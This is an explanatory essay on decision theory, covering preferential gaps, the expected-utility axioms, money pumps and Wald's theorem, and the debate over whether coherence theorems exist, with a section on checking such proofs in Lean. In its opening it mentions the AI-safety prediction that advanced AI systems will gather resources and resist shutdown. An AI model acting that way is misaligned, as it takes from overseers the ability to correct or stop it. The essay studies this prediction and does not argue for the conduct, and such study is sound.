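# Coherence theorems and money-pump arguments: what has been proved about rational agents, and what a machine proof could settle

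## What are preferences, expected utility, money pumps and machine-checked proofs?

Decision theorists have long argued over the claim that an agent nobody can exploit must act as if it maximizes expected utility. To maximize expected utility is to rank uncertain options by the average value of their possible results, weighting each result by its probability. On this view, an agent whose preferences don't fit that pattern will accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off. Philosophers use the claim to defend expected utility theory as an account of rationality. Writers on AI safety use it to predict that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed, inclined to gather resources and resistant to shutdown. Arguments for the claim are called coherence arguments.

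Many of those writers add that "coherence theorems" prove the claim. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, answered that none of the theorems usually cited proves it. He argued that this leaves only money-pump arguments, stories in which an agent trades its way into a loss, and that these depend on premises that may well be false.

### Preferences and preferential gaps

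Most choices have uncertain results, so expected utility theory compares prospects. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book defending the theory, defines a prospect (many writers say "lottery") as a probability distribution over final outcomes. A final outcome is a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. A raffle ticket gives its holder a prospect. A cup of coffee that is certain to arrive also counts as one, called a sure prospect because it has only one possible outcome.

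The basic relation is "at least as preferred as", for which the symbol is ≿. Three more relations follow from it by definition:

- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: both hold.
- A preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither holds.

If preferences are dispositions to choose, an agent repeatedly offered X or Y will reliably take X, reliably take Y, or waver. Thornley argues that wavering can come from either indifference or a preferential gap, and that a small change to one option shows which. The gap is easy to overlook if all wavering is treated as indifference. Suppose an agent has no strict preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If it prefers a pot once a bill is added to it, and prefers the other pot if a bill is removed instead, it was indifferent. The same agent may also have no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and its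 long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar bill to the egg may leave it still undecided. If so, there was a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

Gustafsson points out that without this test, one could relabel all of an expected-utility maximizer's indifferences as gaps, and the relabelled agent would be no easier to exploit than the original. He therefore stipulates that a real gap must remain after at least some sourings. A souring of A, written A−, is a version of A that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, such as the egg minus a dollar. An agent with a gap between A and B can prefer A to A− and still have a gap between A− and B. If every souring of one option would make the agent prefer the other, Gustafsson counts the agent as indifferent between the two.

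A gap is also different from not having compared the options yet. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two prospects in a certain way if one were to compare them. He likens this to a pocket calculator, which has a procedure for adding any two numbers rather than a stored list of sums. An agent with a gap would place neither option at least as high as the other even if it compared them.

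### Expected utility and the four axioms

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose preferences fit the following formula for some function u, which assigns a real number (a utility) to each final outcome o. Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X, and the sums run over all outcomes:

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o)

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which an agent chooses between £100 for certain and a lottery that pays £1,000 with probability 20% and nothing otherwise. The lottery pays £200 on average. If the agent's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the agent takes the £100. For an agent whose utility rises in proportion to money, £1,000 has a utility of 10 and the lottery has an expected utility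 of 2, so that agent takes the lottery. Both agents maximize expected utility. The theory does not require an agent to maximize expected money or to value any particular thing.

The agent doesn't need to have the numbers in its head either. Utilities describe preferences, and many sets of numbers can describe the same preferences. If we double the cautious agent's utilities and add ten, they become 10, 12 and 18, and the lottery scores 11.6 against 12, so the agent makes the same choice.

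The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern connected this formula to conditions that don't involve numerical utilities. If compound lotteries follow the ordinary rules of probability and each prospect has finitely many possible outcomes, an agent's preferences fit the formula for some u exactly when they satisfy four axioms. In the table, XpZ is a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

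| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X |
| Transitivity | "At least as preferred" carries along a chain. | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |
| Independence | A strict preference survives when the same chance of a third prospect goes into both sides. | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then XpZ ≻ YpZ |
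| Continuity | If Y ranks strictly between X and Z, some gamble on X and Z beats Y and some other gamble on them loses to it. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 |

The agent torn between the egg and the album violates completeness. Gustafsson gives cases for each of the other three axioms in which an agent who violates the axiom does not look especially foolish.

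Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste and prefers sweeter coffee. She cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but she can tell one from three. She is therefore indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but strictly prefers three to one. This violates transitivity, because one lump is at least as preferred as two and two lumps are at least as preferred as three, but one is not at least as preferred as three.

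People deliberately violate independence more often than any other axiom. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because the gamble might leave them with nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because either choice might leave them with nothing and $3 million is the bigger prize. But the second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option. No utility function fits both preferences. Let the utility of nothing be 0. The first preference gives u($1M) > ½ u($3M). The second gives ⅓ u($3M) > ⅔ u($1M), and multiplying both sides by 3/2 gives ½ u($3M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first inequality.

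Continuity fails for a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, for the extra bar. If the utilities are 2, 1 and minus one million, a risk of death below about one in a million is worth taking. Lowering the utility of death shrinks the acceptable risk, but it stays above zero as long as that utility is finite.

### The dean and the three contracts

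Money pumps are meant to give people a reason to obey the axioms. Gustafsson's book opens with a story set in 1955, in which a university has offered an academic a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B because it carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But C pays enough more than A to outweigh the difference in prestige, so the academic prefers C to A. In symbols, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

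The dean hints that he could replace contract A with C for a payment, and the academic gives him $20. The dean then suggests that B might suit better than C, and the academic pays another $20 to switch. When the dean mentions A's prestige, the academic pays a third $20 to switch back. The academic now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean is hinting at C again.

These preferences violate transitivity, and no utilities fit them, since u(A) would have to be greater than itself. In the story, they also cost the academic money. A money pump is a sequence of choices, known in advance, through which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. The choices must be known in advance because losing to someone with better information need not reveal any fault in one's preferences. The academic seems not to foresee the later offers, and foresight defeats this simple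 version of the pump, but a better-designed sequence of offers works even against an agent with foresight.

The problem is that the academic followed a dominated strategy, which Thornley defines as one that is worse than some available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Refusing every trade would have left the academic with the same contract and an extra $60. Losing money is not irrational in itself, since, as Gustafsson remarks, an agent with no preference for more money does nothing irrational by losing it freely. The story also depends on the academic being willing to pay at all, which Gustafsson secures with an explicit premise that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, so that some souring of X is still preferred to Y.

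From "this agent would lose $60", philosophers such as Gustafsson conclude that rationality requires the axiom. In AI safety, the usual conclusion is a prediction that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Both conclusions need further premises about how agents choose over time, which is why Thornley denies that they are theorems. He is right about the conclusions taken alone. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is also conditional on its axioms, and anyone can give a money-pump argument the same form by stating all of its premises as assumptions. A computer can then check whether the conclusion follows from them.

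### What a proof assistant checks

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants. Lean is the most popular, and others include Isabelle and Rocq. Lean's main library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use.

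A user gives the program definitions, a statement and a proof. In a very small example from decision theory, the definitions would introduce a collection of prospects, a relation ≿ on them, and strict preference in terms of ≿ as above. The statement might be that if ≿ is transitive, then no A, B and C satisfy A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. If there were such a cycle, then A ≿ B and B ≿ C by the definition of ≻, so A ≿ C by transitivity. But C ≻ A means, in part, that A ≿ C does not hold, which is a contradiction. In Lean, each step of this proof is an expression in a formal language, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of the logic.

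Everything outside the kernel can be unreliable without harm. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a paper on a Lean verification project, notes that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel will reject it. The kernel will also reject an invalid proof written by an AI system, and this now matters a good deal. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Hales reports, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days. Nobody will read a proof that long in full, but it can still be trusted if the kernel is sound.

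Kernels sometimes have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. According to De Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the file exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel and got past a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, through an unrelated bug. Another user reduced the exploit to a short example and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, points out that users have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Triggering the Lean bug took code that bypassed the normal front end and sent a malformed definition straight to the kernel, so an honest formalization of a few pages of decision theory is unlikely to run into such a bug.

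A successful check therefore gives very strong grounds for only one claim, that the conclusion follows from the stated premises and definitions. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, warns that a theorem can show Lean's mark of success even if it relies on a hole left with the keyword "sorry" or on a new axiom the user has declared. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. If the list includes any beyond Lean's three standard ones, the theorem holds only relative to those extra assumptions.

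The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a plausible-looking two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This version is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would compile, so the author would find out. Other wrong statements can be proved, and then the compiling proof does not reveal the mistake. OpenAI released a large batch of mathematics papers in October 2026, and of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. According to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaborative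 project in Lean, only human review can catch a faulty statement.

A small mistake in formalizing an axiom can make a theorem about agents vacuously true. Suppose someone types ≻ instead of ≿ in the completeness axiom, so that it says that for all X and Y, X ≻ Y or Y ≻ X. This includes the case where X and Y are the same prospect, and X ≻ X is impossible by definition, so no agent satisfies the axiom. Lean's kernel would therefore accept a proof that every agent satisfying it maximizes expected utility, and also a proof that every agent satisfying it fails to.

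A machine-checked proof does not establish that its premises are true. The developers of seL4, an operating-system core with a machine-checked proof of correctness, list the conditions under which the proof applies to a real machine, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that cosmic rays can break them. The premises of money-pump arguments are harder to test than hardware. Gustafsson lists ten for his completeness argument alone, including Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, and not on options it has already passed up. A formal version of his argument would show that completeness follows if all ten hold. Lean would also check proofs that took the negation of Decision-Tree Separability as a premise.

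## What do the theorems cited as coherence theorems say?

The claim that unexploitable agents must maximize expected utility seems to have entered AI safety through the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. His *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) argued that self-improving AI systems will converge on the structure that von Neumann's economics ascribes to rational agents. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales draws his own version of this prediction from Omohundro, who offered a proof, and from a later essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed to a family of existing theorems.

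### Omohundro's proof and its gaps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed their axioms. Omohundro wanted the same theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms" (quoted in Thornley). A vulnerability is a way to make a system lose resources and get nothing in return.

*Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (Smith 2008) retells the proof step by step. An agent with cyclic preferences, like the academic, will keep paying to trade around the loop forever, so an agent without vulnerabilities has no such preferences. To extend the argument to risk, suppose an agent would buy or sell A for $10 and B for nothing, but values a ticket that yields A or B on a coin toss at $6. A bookmaker sells it the ticket for $6, tosses the coin and buys back the prize, which costs $10 half the time and nothing the other half. The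 bookmaker makes a dollar a round on average and, over enough rounds, is almost certain to make a large profit. The agent can avoid this only if it values every ticket at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' values. No loop of this kind can trap an expected-utility maximizer, because each trade it accepts leaves its expected utility at least as high as before.

Thornley finds two errors in the original. First, Omohundro ignores completeness, so he assumes that preferences without cycles must be transitive, and that transitive preferences must rank every pair of options. An agent may prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C. Its preferences are then not transitive, but they contain no cycle for a bookmaker to exploit. The agent torn between the egg and the album could have transitive preferences and still not rank those two. Second, Omohundro ignores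 continuity. Someone who will accept no risk of death for a second candy bar has no finite price for staying alive, so the bookmaker cannot begin the calculation. Omohundro describes his argument about risk as a simpler variant of a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green. But Green assumed every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence, and even then claimed "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence.

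The coin-toss step, as Smith presents it, has another weakness. The bookmaker profits only on average, and insurers profit in the same way from expected-utility maximizers who dislike risk. The cautious agent who took £100 over a lottery worth £200 on average would also sell that lottery for £100, and the buyer would gain £100 on average. So the step also applies to some agents who maximize expected utility, unless their utility rises in proportion to money. Smith acknowledges that the argument assumes something like money, and agents who will pay it to reach better states.

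### Yudkowsky's essay

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, made the case to general readers, mostly through examples. In one, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than if she had made no trades. No single exchange rate is consistent with all three trades, since she gave 4 apples for each orange and later accepted 2 apples for one orange and 3 for another.

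Yudkowsky concludes that for each kind of self-defeating behavior an agent avoids, we can ascribe some consistency property to it. This is the loose sense of "coherence theorem". He also makes the strict claim, without proving it, that failing to look like an expected-utility agent "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". In a footnote, he concedes that nothing in the essay is really a coherence theorem and that his examples are intuitive arguments that one ought to exist. He refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument, but says he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration.

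### Six results and their hypotheses

Thornley used "coherence theorem" in the strict sense, to mean a theorem stating that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy. He examined the results that other writers had cited as coherence theorems and found that none of them met this definition.

| Result | Hypotheses | Conclusion | Does loss come into it? |
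|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Known probabilities; preferences over prospects that are complete, transitive, independent and continuous | The preferences fit the expected-utility formula for some utility function | No |
| Savage | Preferences over acts (assignments of outcomes to states of the world) that satisfy seven axioms, including completeness and transitivity | The preferences fit the formula for some utility function and some probabilities, both of which come from the preferences | No |
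| Bolker–Jeffrey | Complete, transitive preferences over propositions, with conditions on how "A or B" ranks against A and B, plus continuity | Some probabilities and values fit the preferences, and the value of "A or B" is a weighted average when A and B exclude each other | No |
| Cox | Numerical degrees of belief that obey certain consistency rules | The degrees of belief are probabilities, perhaps on another scale | No |
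| Dutch book theorems | Credences (degrees of belief) that fix the prices at which the agent bets | A bookmaker can guarantee the agent a loss if and only if the credences break the probability axioms, or the agent updates them by a rule other than conditionalization | Yes |
| Wald's complete class theorem | A numerical payoff for every policy in every state; mixed policies allowed | Every undominated policy maximizes a weighted average of its payoffs across states | Yes |

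The first three are representation theorems, which show that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be described by a certain kind of function. Savage's is the most ambitious because it assumes no probabilities. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) states that preferences over acts satisfy Savage's seven axioms if and only if there are a bounded utility function and a unique, nonatomic, finitely additive probability measure that together rank acts by expected utility in the same order as the preferences do. "Nonatomic" means roughly that any event with a positive probability can be split into less probable ones. "Finitely additive" means that probabilities add up over any finite number of mutually exclusive events, though perhaps not over infinitely many.

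Because of that last condition, an agent can obey all seven axioms and still be indifferent between an act and another act that is better in every state, as *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) shows. Suppose the states are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. With finite additivity, each single state can have probability zero although all of them together have probability one. Act f pays nothing, act g pays 1/n in state n, and utility equals the payment. The first thousand states have a total probability of zero, so they add nothing to the expected utility of g. In every other state g pays less than a thousandth, so its expected utility is also less than a thousandth. The same reasoning works with any larger number in place of a thousand, so the expected utility of g must be zero, the same as for f.

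The example needs infinitely many states and gains that shrink towards zero, so it has little bearing on what a physical machine would do. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference abstract, lists several ways to rule it out, such as requiring probabilities to add up over infinite sequences of events or adding dominance as an axiom. The example still counts against reading Savage's theorem as a result about avoiding loss, because an agent that meets all his conditions could pick f over g without going against its preferences.

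Cox's theorem is about beliefs, not preferences. Cox found conditions under which a person's degrees of belief can be translated into probabilities. For example, odds of 3 to 1 in favor of rain translate into a probability of 75%.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. In a version of one of Yudkowsky's examples, a bookmaker will buy or sell any number of tickets at fixed prices, and each winning ticket pays $1. A ticket on rain costs 60 cents. A ticket on the match being called off if it rains costs 70 cents, refunded if it stays dry. A ticket on it raining and the match being called off costs 20 cents, though the other two prices imply 42 cents (0.6 × 0.7). A customer sells the bookmaker ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third. The bookmaker then loses $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the match goes ahead.

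The bookmaker's problem is its credences. The person who violated independence by taking the sure $1 million can still have faultless probabilities for every coin and die. Dutch book theorems give no argument against that person, which is why Thornley sets them aside. Even as results about belief, they assume that the agent buys and sells at the same price. An agent that buys tickets on rain only at 50 cents or less, and sells them only at 70 cents or more, can avoid every sure loss without assigning a precise probability to rain.

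### Wald's theorem with two states

The remaining theorem is Wald's complete class theorem, which the better-informed defenders had in mind all along. John Wentworth, who nominated Yudkowsky's essay for LessWrong's annual review, complained that most people who object to coherence results have dealt only with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and have never heard of Wald.

A street trader has to stock either umbrellas or sunglasses. The right stock for the weather gives her 10 units of utility, and the wrong stock gives her 0. For a fee worth 1 unit, she can buy a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether the weather is rainy or dry. A policy specifies what she does after each possible observation. If she buys the forecast and follows it, her average payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7 in either weather.

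Given a weight w between 0 and 1 for rain, each policy's weighted average payoff is w times its payoff in rain plus 1 − w times its payoff in dry weather.

| Policy | Payoff in rain | Payoff when dry | Weighted average | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always umbrellas | 10 | 0 | 10w | w ≥ 0.7 |
| Always sunglasses | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | w ≤ 0.3 |
| Buy the forecast and follow it | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.3 ≤ w ≤ 0.7 |
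| Buy the forecast and do the opposite | 1 | 1 | 1 | never |

Doing the opposite of the forecast is never the best policy, whatever the weights, because it is dominated: following the forecast pays more in both states. The other three policies are undominated, and each is best for some weights. If w is the trader's probability of rain, these three are the policies a Bayesian would choose, depending on her prior. With a prior of 0.6, a forecast of rain raises her probability of rain to about 86% and a dry forecast lowers it to about 27%, so she stocks what the forecast suggests. A trader who just follows the forecast, and has never thought about probability, behaves the same way.

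She can also mix policies. If she tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between "always umbrellas" and following the forecast, her average payoffs are 8.5 in rain and 3.5 when dry. On a graph with coordinates (rain payoff, dry payoff), the four policies are the corners of a quadrilateral, and their mixtures fill it in. The undominated policies lie on the two edges from (0, 10) to (7, 7) and from (7, 7) to (10, 0). When w is 0.7, every point on the second edge has a weighted average of 7, and no point elsewhere in the quadrilateral has a higher one. The same is true of the first edge when w is 0.3.

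The general proof for two states follows the picture. Let p be an undominated pair of payoffs. No available pair beats p in both states, so the set of available pairs does not overlap the set of pairs that beat p in both states. Both sets are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of a set stays inside it. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a straight line runs between the two sets, and it must pass through p. The line has the equation a·(rain payoff) + b·(dry payoff) = c, with the available pairs on the side where the sum is at most c. Neither a nor b can be negative, because the better pairs extend without limit upwards and to the right, and a negative coefficient would put some of them on the wrong side. Dividing a and b by their total turns them into weights that add up to one, and p has the highest weighted average of any available pair.

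*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives this argument for any finite number of states. It uses losses, so the undominated policies lie on the lower boundary of the set. Its first lemma is that mixing makes the set convex.

The theorem is false if the trader cannot mix policies. If the price of the forecast rises from 1 to 4, following it pays 4 in either weather. Neither "always umbrellas" nor "always sunglasses" dominates following the forecast, since each pays 0 in one of the states. But whatever weights the two states get, one of these policies has a weighted average of at least 5, so following the forecast is undominated yet maximizes no weighted average. If the trader can mix, a coin toss between umbrellas and sunglasses pays 5 on average in either weather, which dominates following the forecast.

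The converse, that a policy which maximizes expected utility is undominated, can fail when a state has probability zero. Suppose the trader could stock umbrellas and burn one unit of utility whenever the day is dry, for payoffs of 10 in rain and −1 otherwise. If rain has probability 1, this policy ties for best, though "always umbrellas" dominates it. Thornley therefore states the theorem as an equivalence with a positive probability on every state. This equivalence holds for finitely many states and finitely many policies to mix, but it can fail where the set of payoffs has a curved edge. In a disc of radius 1 around the origin, nothing dominates the point (1, 0), yet it maximizes expected payoff only when the second state has probability zero. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) notes that with infinitely many states, some undominated policies may be only limits of Bayesian ones.

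### What the payoff numbers take for granted

Every cell in the trader's table contains a number, and the theorem depends heavily on those numbers. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a reference page sympathetic to coherence arguments, lists "a quantitative utility function on outcomes" among Wald's assumptions. An agent with a preferential gap has no such function. Suppose it prefers A to A− but has gaps between B and A and between B and A−. A's number must then be higher than A−'s. If B's number is also higher than A−'s, the agent should prefer B to A−. If it isn't, the agent should prefer A to B. The agent has neither preference, so no number for B fits. In the comments under his post, Thornley explained that without completeness there are no utilities, so there is no list of payoffs for each policy, and therefore no line to separate one set from the other and no weights to read off that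 line.

Wald's theorem assumes more than the completeness and transitivity that Thornley attributes to it. When the trader tosses a coin between two policies, the proof values the result at the average of their payoffs, and it treats the forecast's 80% accuracy the same way. An agent that violates independence may be able to rank every prize, but no assignment of numbers to prizes makes the agent value every gamble at the average of its prizes' numbers. So the theorem assumes expected utility where the chances are known, and can't be used to derive it. The theorem adds weights for states whose chances are unknown, which is a real achievement because von Neumann and Morgenstern didn't provide any.

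The weights need not be beliefs, either. In a comment under *Complete Class*, a 2018 post by abramdemski, the same hyperplane argument yields a weight for each member of a coalition. *A fungibility theorem* applies the argument to an agent with several values and shows that any undominated policy maximizes some weighted sum of them. This doesn't make up for the missing completeness, because the weights are derived from the policy. If the egg and the album are treated as separate values, some rate of exchange between them will fit whatever undominated policy the agent adopts. But the agent may adopt a policy that fits a different rate when it faces another set of options, and the theorem doesn't require the two rates to match.

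### The exchange with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky replied under Thornley's post that if the theorem lacked completeness and transitivity, he would use money pumps to supply them. For transitivity, he would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade around the cycle. For completeness, if the agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a pump. He didn't expect the agent to object, because it had no preference either way. He concluded that these arguments and the complete class theorem together give at least one coherence theorem, and that the post's thesis is therefore false.

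Thornley answered that the first pump establishes acyclicity, but representing an agent as an expected-utility maximizer requires transitivity. Another commenter tried to extend the argument toward transitivity with an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, the agent pays a dollar for B and another for A, then trades A for C plus one dollar, so it ends up with C again and a dollar less. Thornley granted the point for indifference but not for an agent with a preferential gap between A and C. An agent can avoid the free swaps by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down.

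Thornley has the stronger logical argument. An agent that lacks a preference between two goods may accept a swap, but its preferences don't require it to, so a proof that it will lose must assume that it accepts. Even if both money pumps worked, they would give Yudkowsky only a complete and transitive ranking. He would also need independence and continuity to show that the agent ranks gambles with known probabilities by expected utility.

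Yudkowsky then replied that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock either, since a rock has no preferences at all. He wanted an example of a powerful thing that steers the future, isn't viewable as Bayesian and isn't dominated. Thornley answered that a rock can be represented as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. He also offered an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" with gaps in its preferences between B and each of A and A−. Yudkowsky asked what this agent would do in response to different inputs. A later commenter came closer to answering by describing an agent that follows Thornley's policy and ranks one basket of apples and bananas above another only if it has no less of either fruit. The commenter asked how an expected-utility maximizer would beat this agent if both were highly intelligent.

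### The word and the claim

Other readers objected mainly to the title. One compared it to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. These readers use "coherence theorem" for any result of the form "avoid this kind of self-defeating behavior and you will have that kind of consistency". Arbital's definition is nearly the same but ends with "or else penalty Y happens". The Dutch book theorems and Wald's theorem fit both definitions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fits less well because it includes no penalty, but Arbital covers it with a second class of theorems, which map consistent beliefs or decisions onto a mathematical structure.

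Thornley defended his usage on the EA Forum by quoting people who had plainly meant the strict sense, including a passage from Yudkowsky's essay. He also told his critics that they could reserve the term for whatever rough category they liked. This settles the dispute about the word but doesn't affect his objection. The loose formula is a theorem if it refers to sure losses from bets and probabilistic credences, but that theorem doesn't constrain preferences. A version about dominated strategies and expected-utility maximization would support the prediction about AI, but none of the six results proves it.

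Some critics denied that anyone needs so strong a claim. One pointed out that an AI could satisfy every axiom except on some trivial matter that never comes up, and the usual worries about it would still apply. Thornley replied that the claim he rejects is already weak, namely that every agent not representable as an expected-utility maximizer will follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Another commenter thought that an agent with one preferential gap is almost a maximizer. Thornley agreed about one gap, but said that an agent can have any number of them, still avoid dominated strategies, and behave quite differently from a maximizer.

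He conceded that someone who set out to build the most powerful agent possible, without much understanding of how it worked, might well end up with something very close to an expected-utility maximizer. But he disputed that these theorems and money pumps make it likely that a powerful agent of another kind will turn into one. When a commenter asked, he acknowledged that his defense of such agents assumes they know in advance which trades are coming, and can predict their own later choices and take them into account.

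## How should an agent choose when it can foresee its later choices?

The academic in the dean's office lost $60 because he considered each offer separately. If he had known about all three in advance, he could have worked out where they led before accepting the first. Since losing to someone better informed proves nothing about an agent's preferences, Gustafsson requires the agent to know every offer and what follows each acceptance or refusal. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, adds that the agent must know any plan the exploiter has. The agent also needs to know its own preferences to predict its later choices, and the arguments assume that these preferences stay the same throughout.

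### The three-offer pump, solved backwards

A pump needs only one payment, so suppose the dean makes the first two trades for free and charges $20 for the last. The academic starts with the full professorship (A), and A− is that job minus $20. He still has the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. He also prefers A− to B, because the extra prestige is worth more than $20 to him. He prefers C to A−, because he prefers C even to A.

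```
Node 1: keep A, or trade it for C
 ├─ keep  → ends with A
 └─ trade → Node 2: keep C, or trade it for B
             ├─ keep  → ends with C
             └─ trade → Node 3: keep B, or trade it for A−
                         ├─ keep  → ends with B
                         └─ trade → ends with A−
```

Backward induction starts with the last choice. At node 3 the academic would trade B for A−. So if he traded at node 2 he would end up with A−, and since he prefers C, he would keep C. Trading at node 1 would therefore leave him with C, which he prefers to A, so he makes that one trade and pays nothing.

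Rabinowicz shows that no scheme of this kind works, however many jobs are in the cycle and however many rounds the dean plans. If the agent refuses the first offer, the scheme ends and the agent keeps what it had. An agent that correctly predicts its own choices will therefore accept the first offer only if it will end up with something it prefers to that.

### Pumps that work despite foresight

That defense works only if a refusal ends the offers. In 1997 Rabinowicz discovered that a persistent exploiter can get around it. Suppose the dean will make three offers and will repeat any offer that the academic refuses. In the last round the academic will accept whatever the dean proposes, because every offer is for a job he prefers to the one he holds. He will get A− if he has accepted both earlier offers, B if he has accepted only one, and C if he has accepted neither. So in the second round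 he does better by accepting, whichever job he holds. In the first round, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B. He therefore accepts all three offers and pays $20 for the job he started with.

This calculation assumes that he would choose rationally even after a choice that backward induction rules out. Critics of backward induction ask why he should expect this. Suppose he expects that if he accepted the first offer, he would foolishly refuse the next two and be left with C. Refusing the first offer leads to B, which he prefers to C, so he refuses it and the pump fails. He can predict the foolish refusals and still be fully rational up to that point, because they would come only after he had mistakenly accepted the first offer.

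In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty thinks Rabinowicz missed this, and quotes Rabinowicz's remark that only the final node comes after a violation of backward induction. Rabinowicz was discussing the ordinary three-offer pump, and the remark is true there. But it is false of the persistent pump, so Dougherty's objection to that pump still holds.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids the problem by changing the order of the offers. In its Upfront Money Pump, the dean first offers to go away for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean offers him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses again, C in exchange for A. Accepting any offer ends the series.

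```
Node 1: pay $20 to end the offers, or refuse
 ├─ pay    → ends with A−
 └─ refuse → Node 2: trade A for B, or refuse
              ├─ trade  → ends with B
              └─ refuse → Node 3: trade A for C, or refuse
                           ├─ trade  → ends with C
                           └─ refuse → ends with A
```

At node 3 the academic would take C, because he prefers it to A. At node 2 he is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At node 1 he is choosing between A− and B, so he pays the $20. He could have kept A for nothing by refusing three times, but he knows he wouldn't refuse the third time.

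Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call a decision problem BI-terminating if, at every node, the move that backward induction recommends ends the problem. The Upfront pump has this property, which allows a proof that assumes much less self-trust. The proof assumes only that the academic stays rational, and keeps trusting his own rationality, at nodes he can reach without making a mistake.

Suppose that refusing at node 1 is rational, so that he reaches node 2 without a mistake. If refusing at node 2 were rational as well, he would expect to choose rationally at node 3 and take C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing B is not rational, and at node 2 he would take B. Refusing at node 1 therefore leads to B, and since he prefers A− to B, refusing there is not rational either. He still has a rational option, according to Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, because paying is plainly rational for someone who expects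 to end up with B otherwise.

If a one-cent price difference does not change the academic's preferences at any price level, he pays $1,000,000.02 at the first node in a version with about 100 million possible offers.

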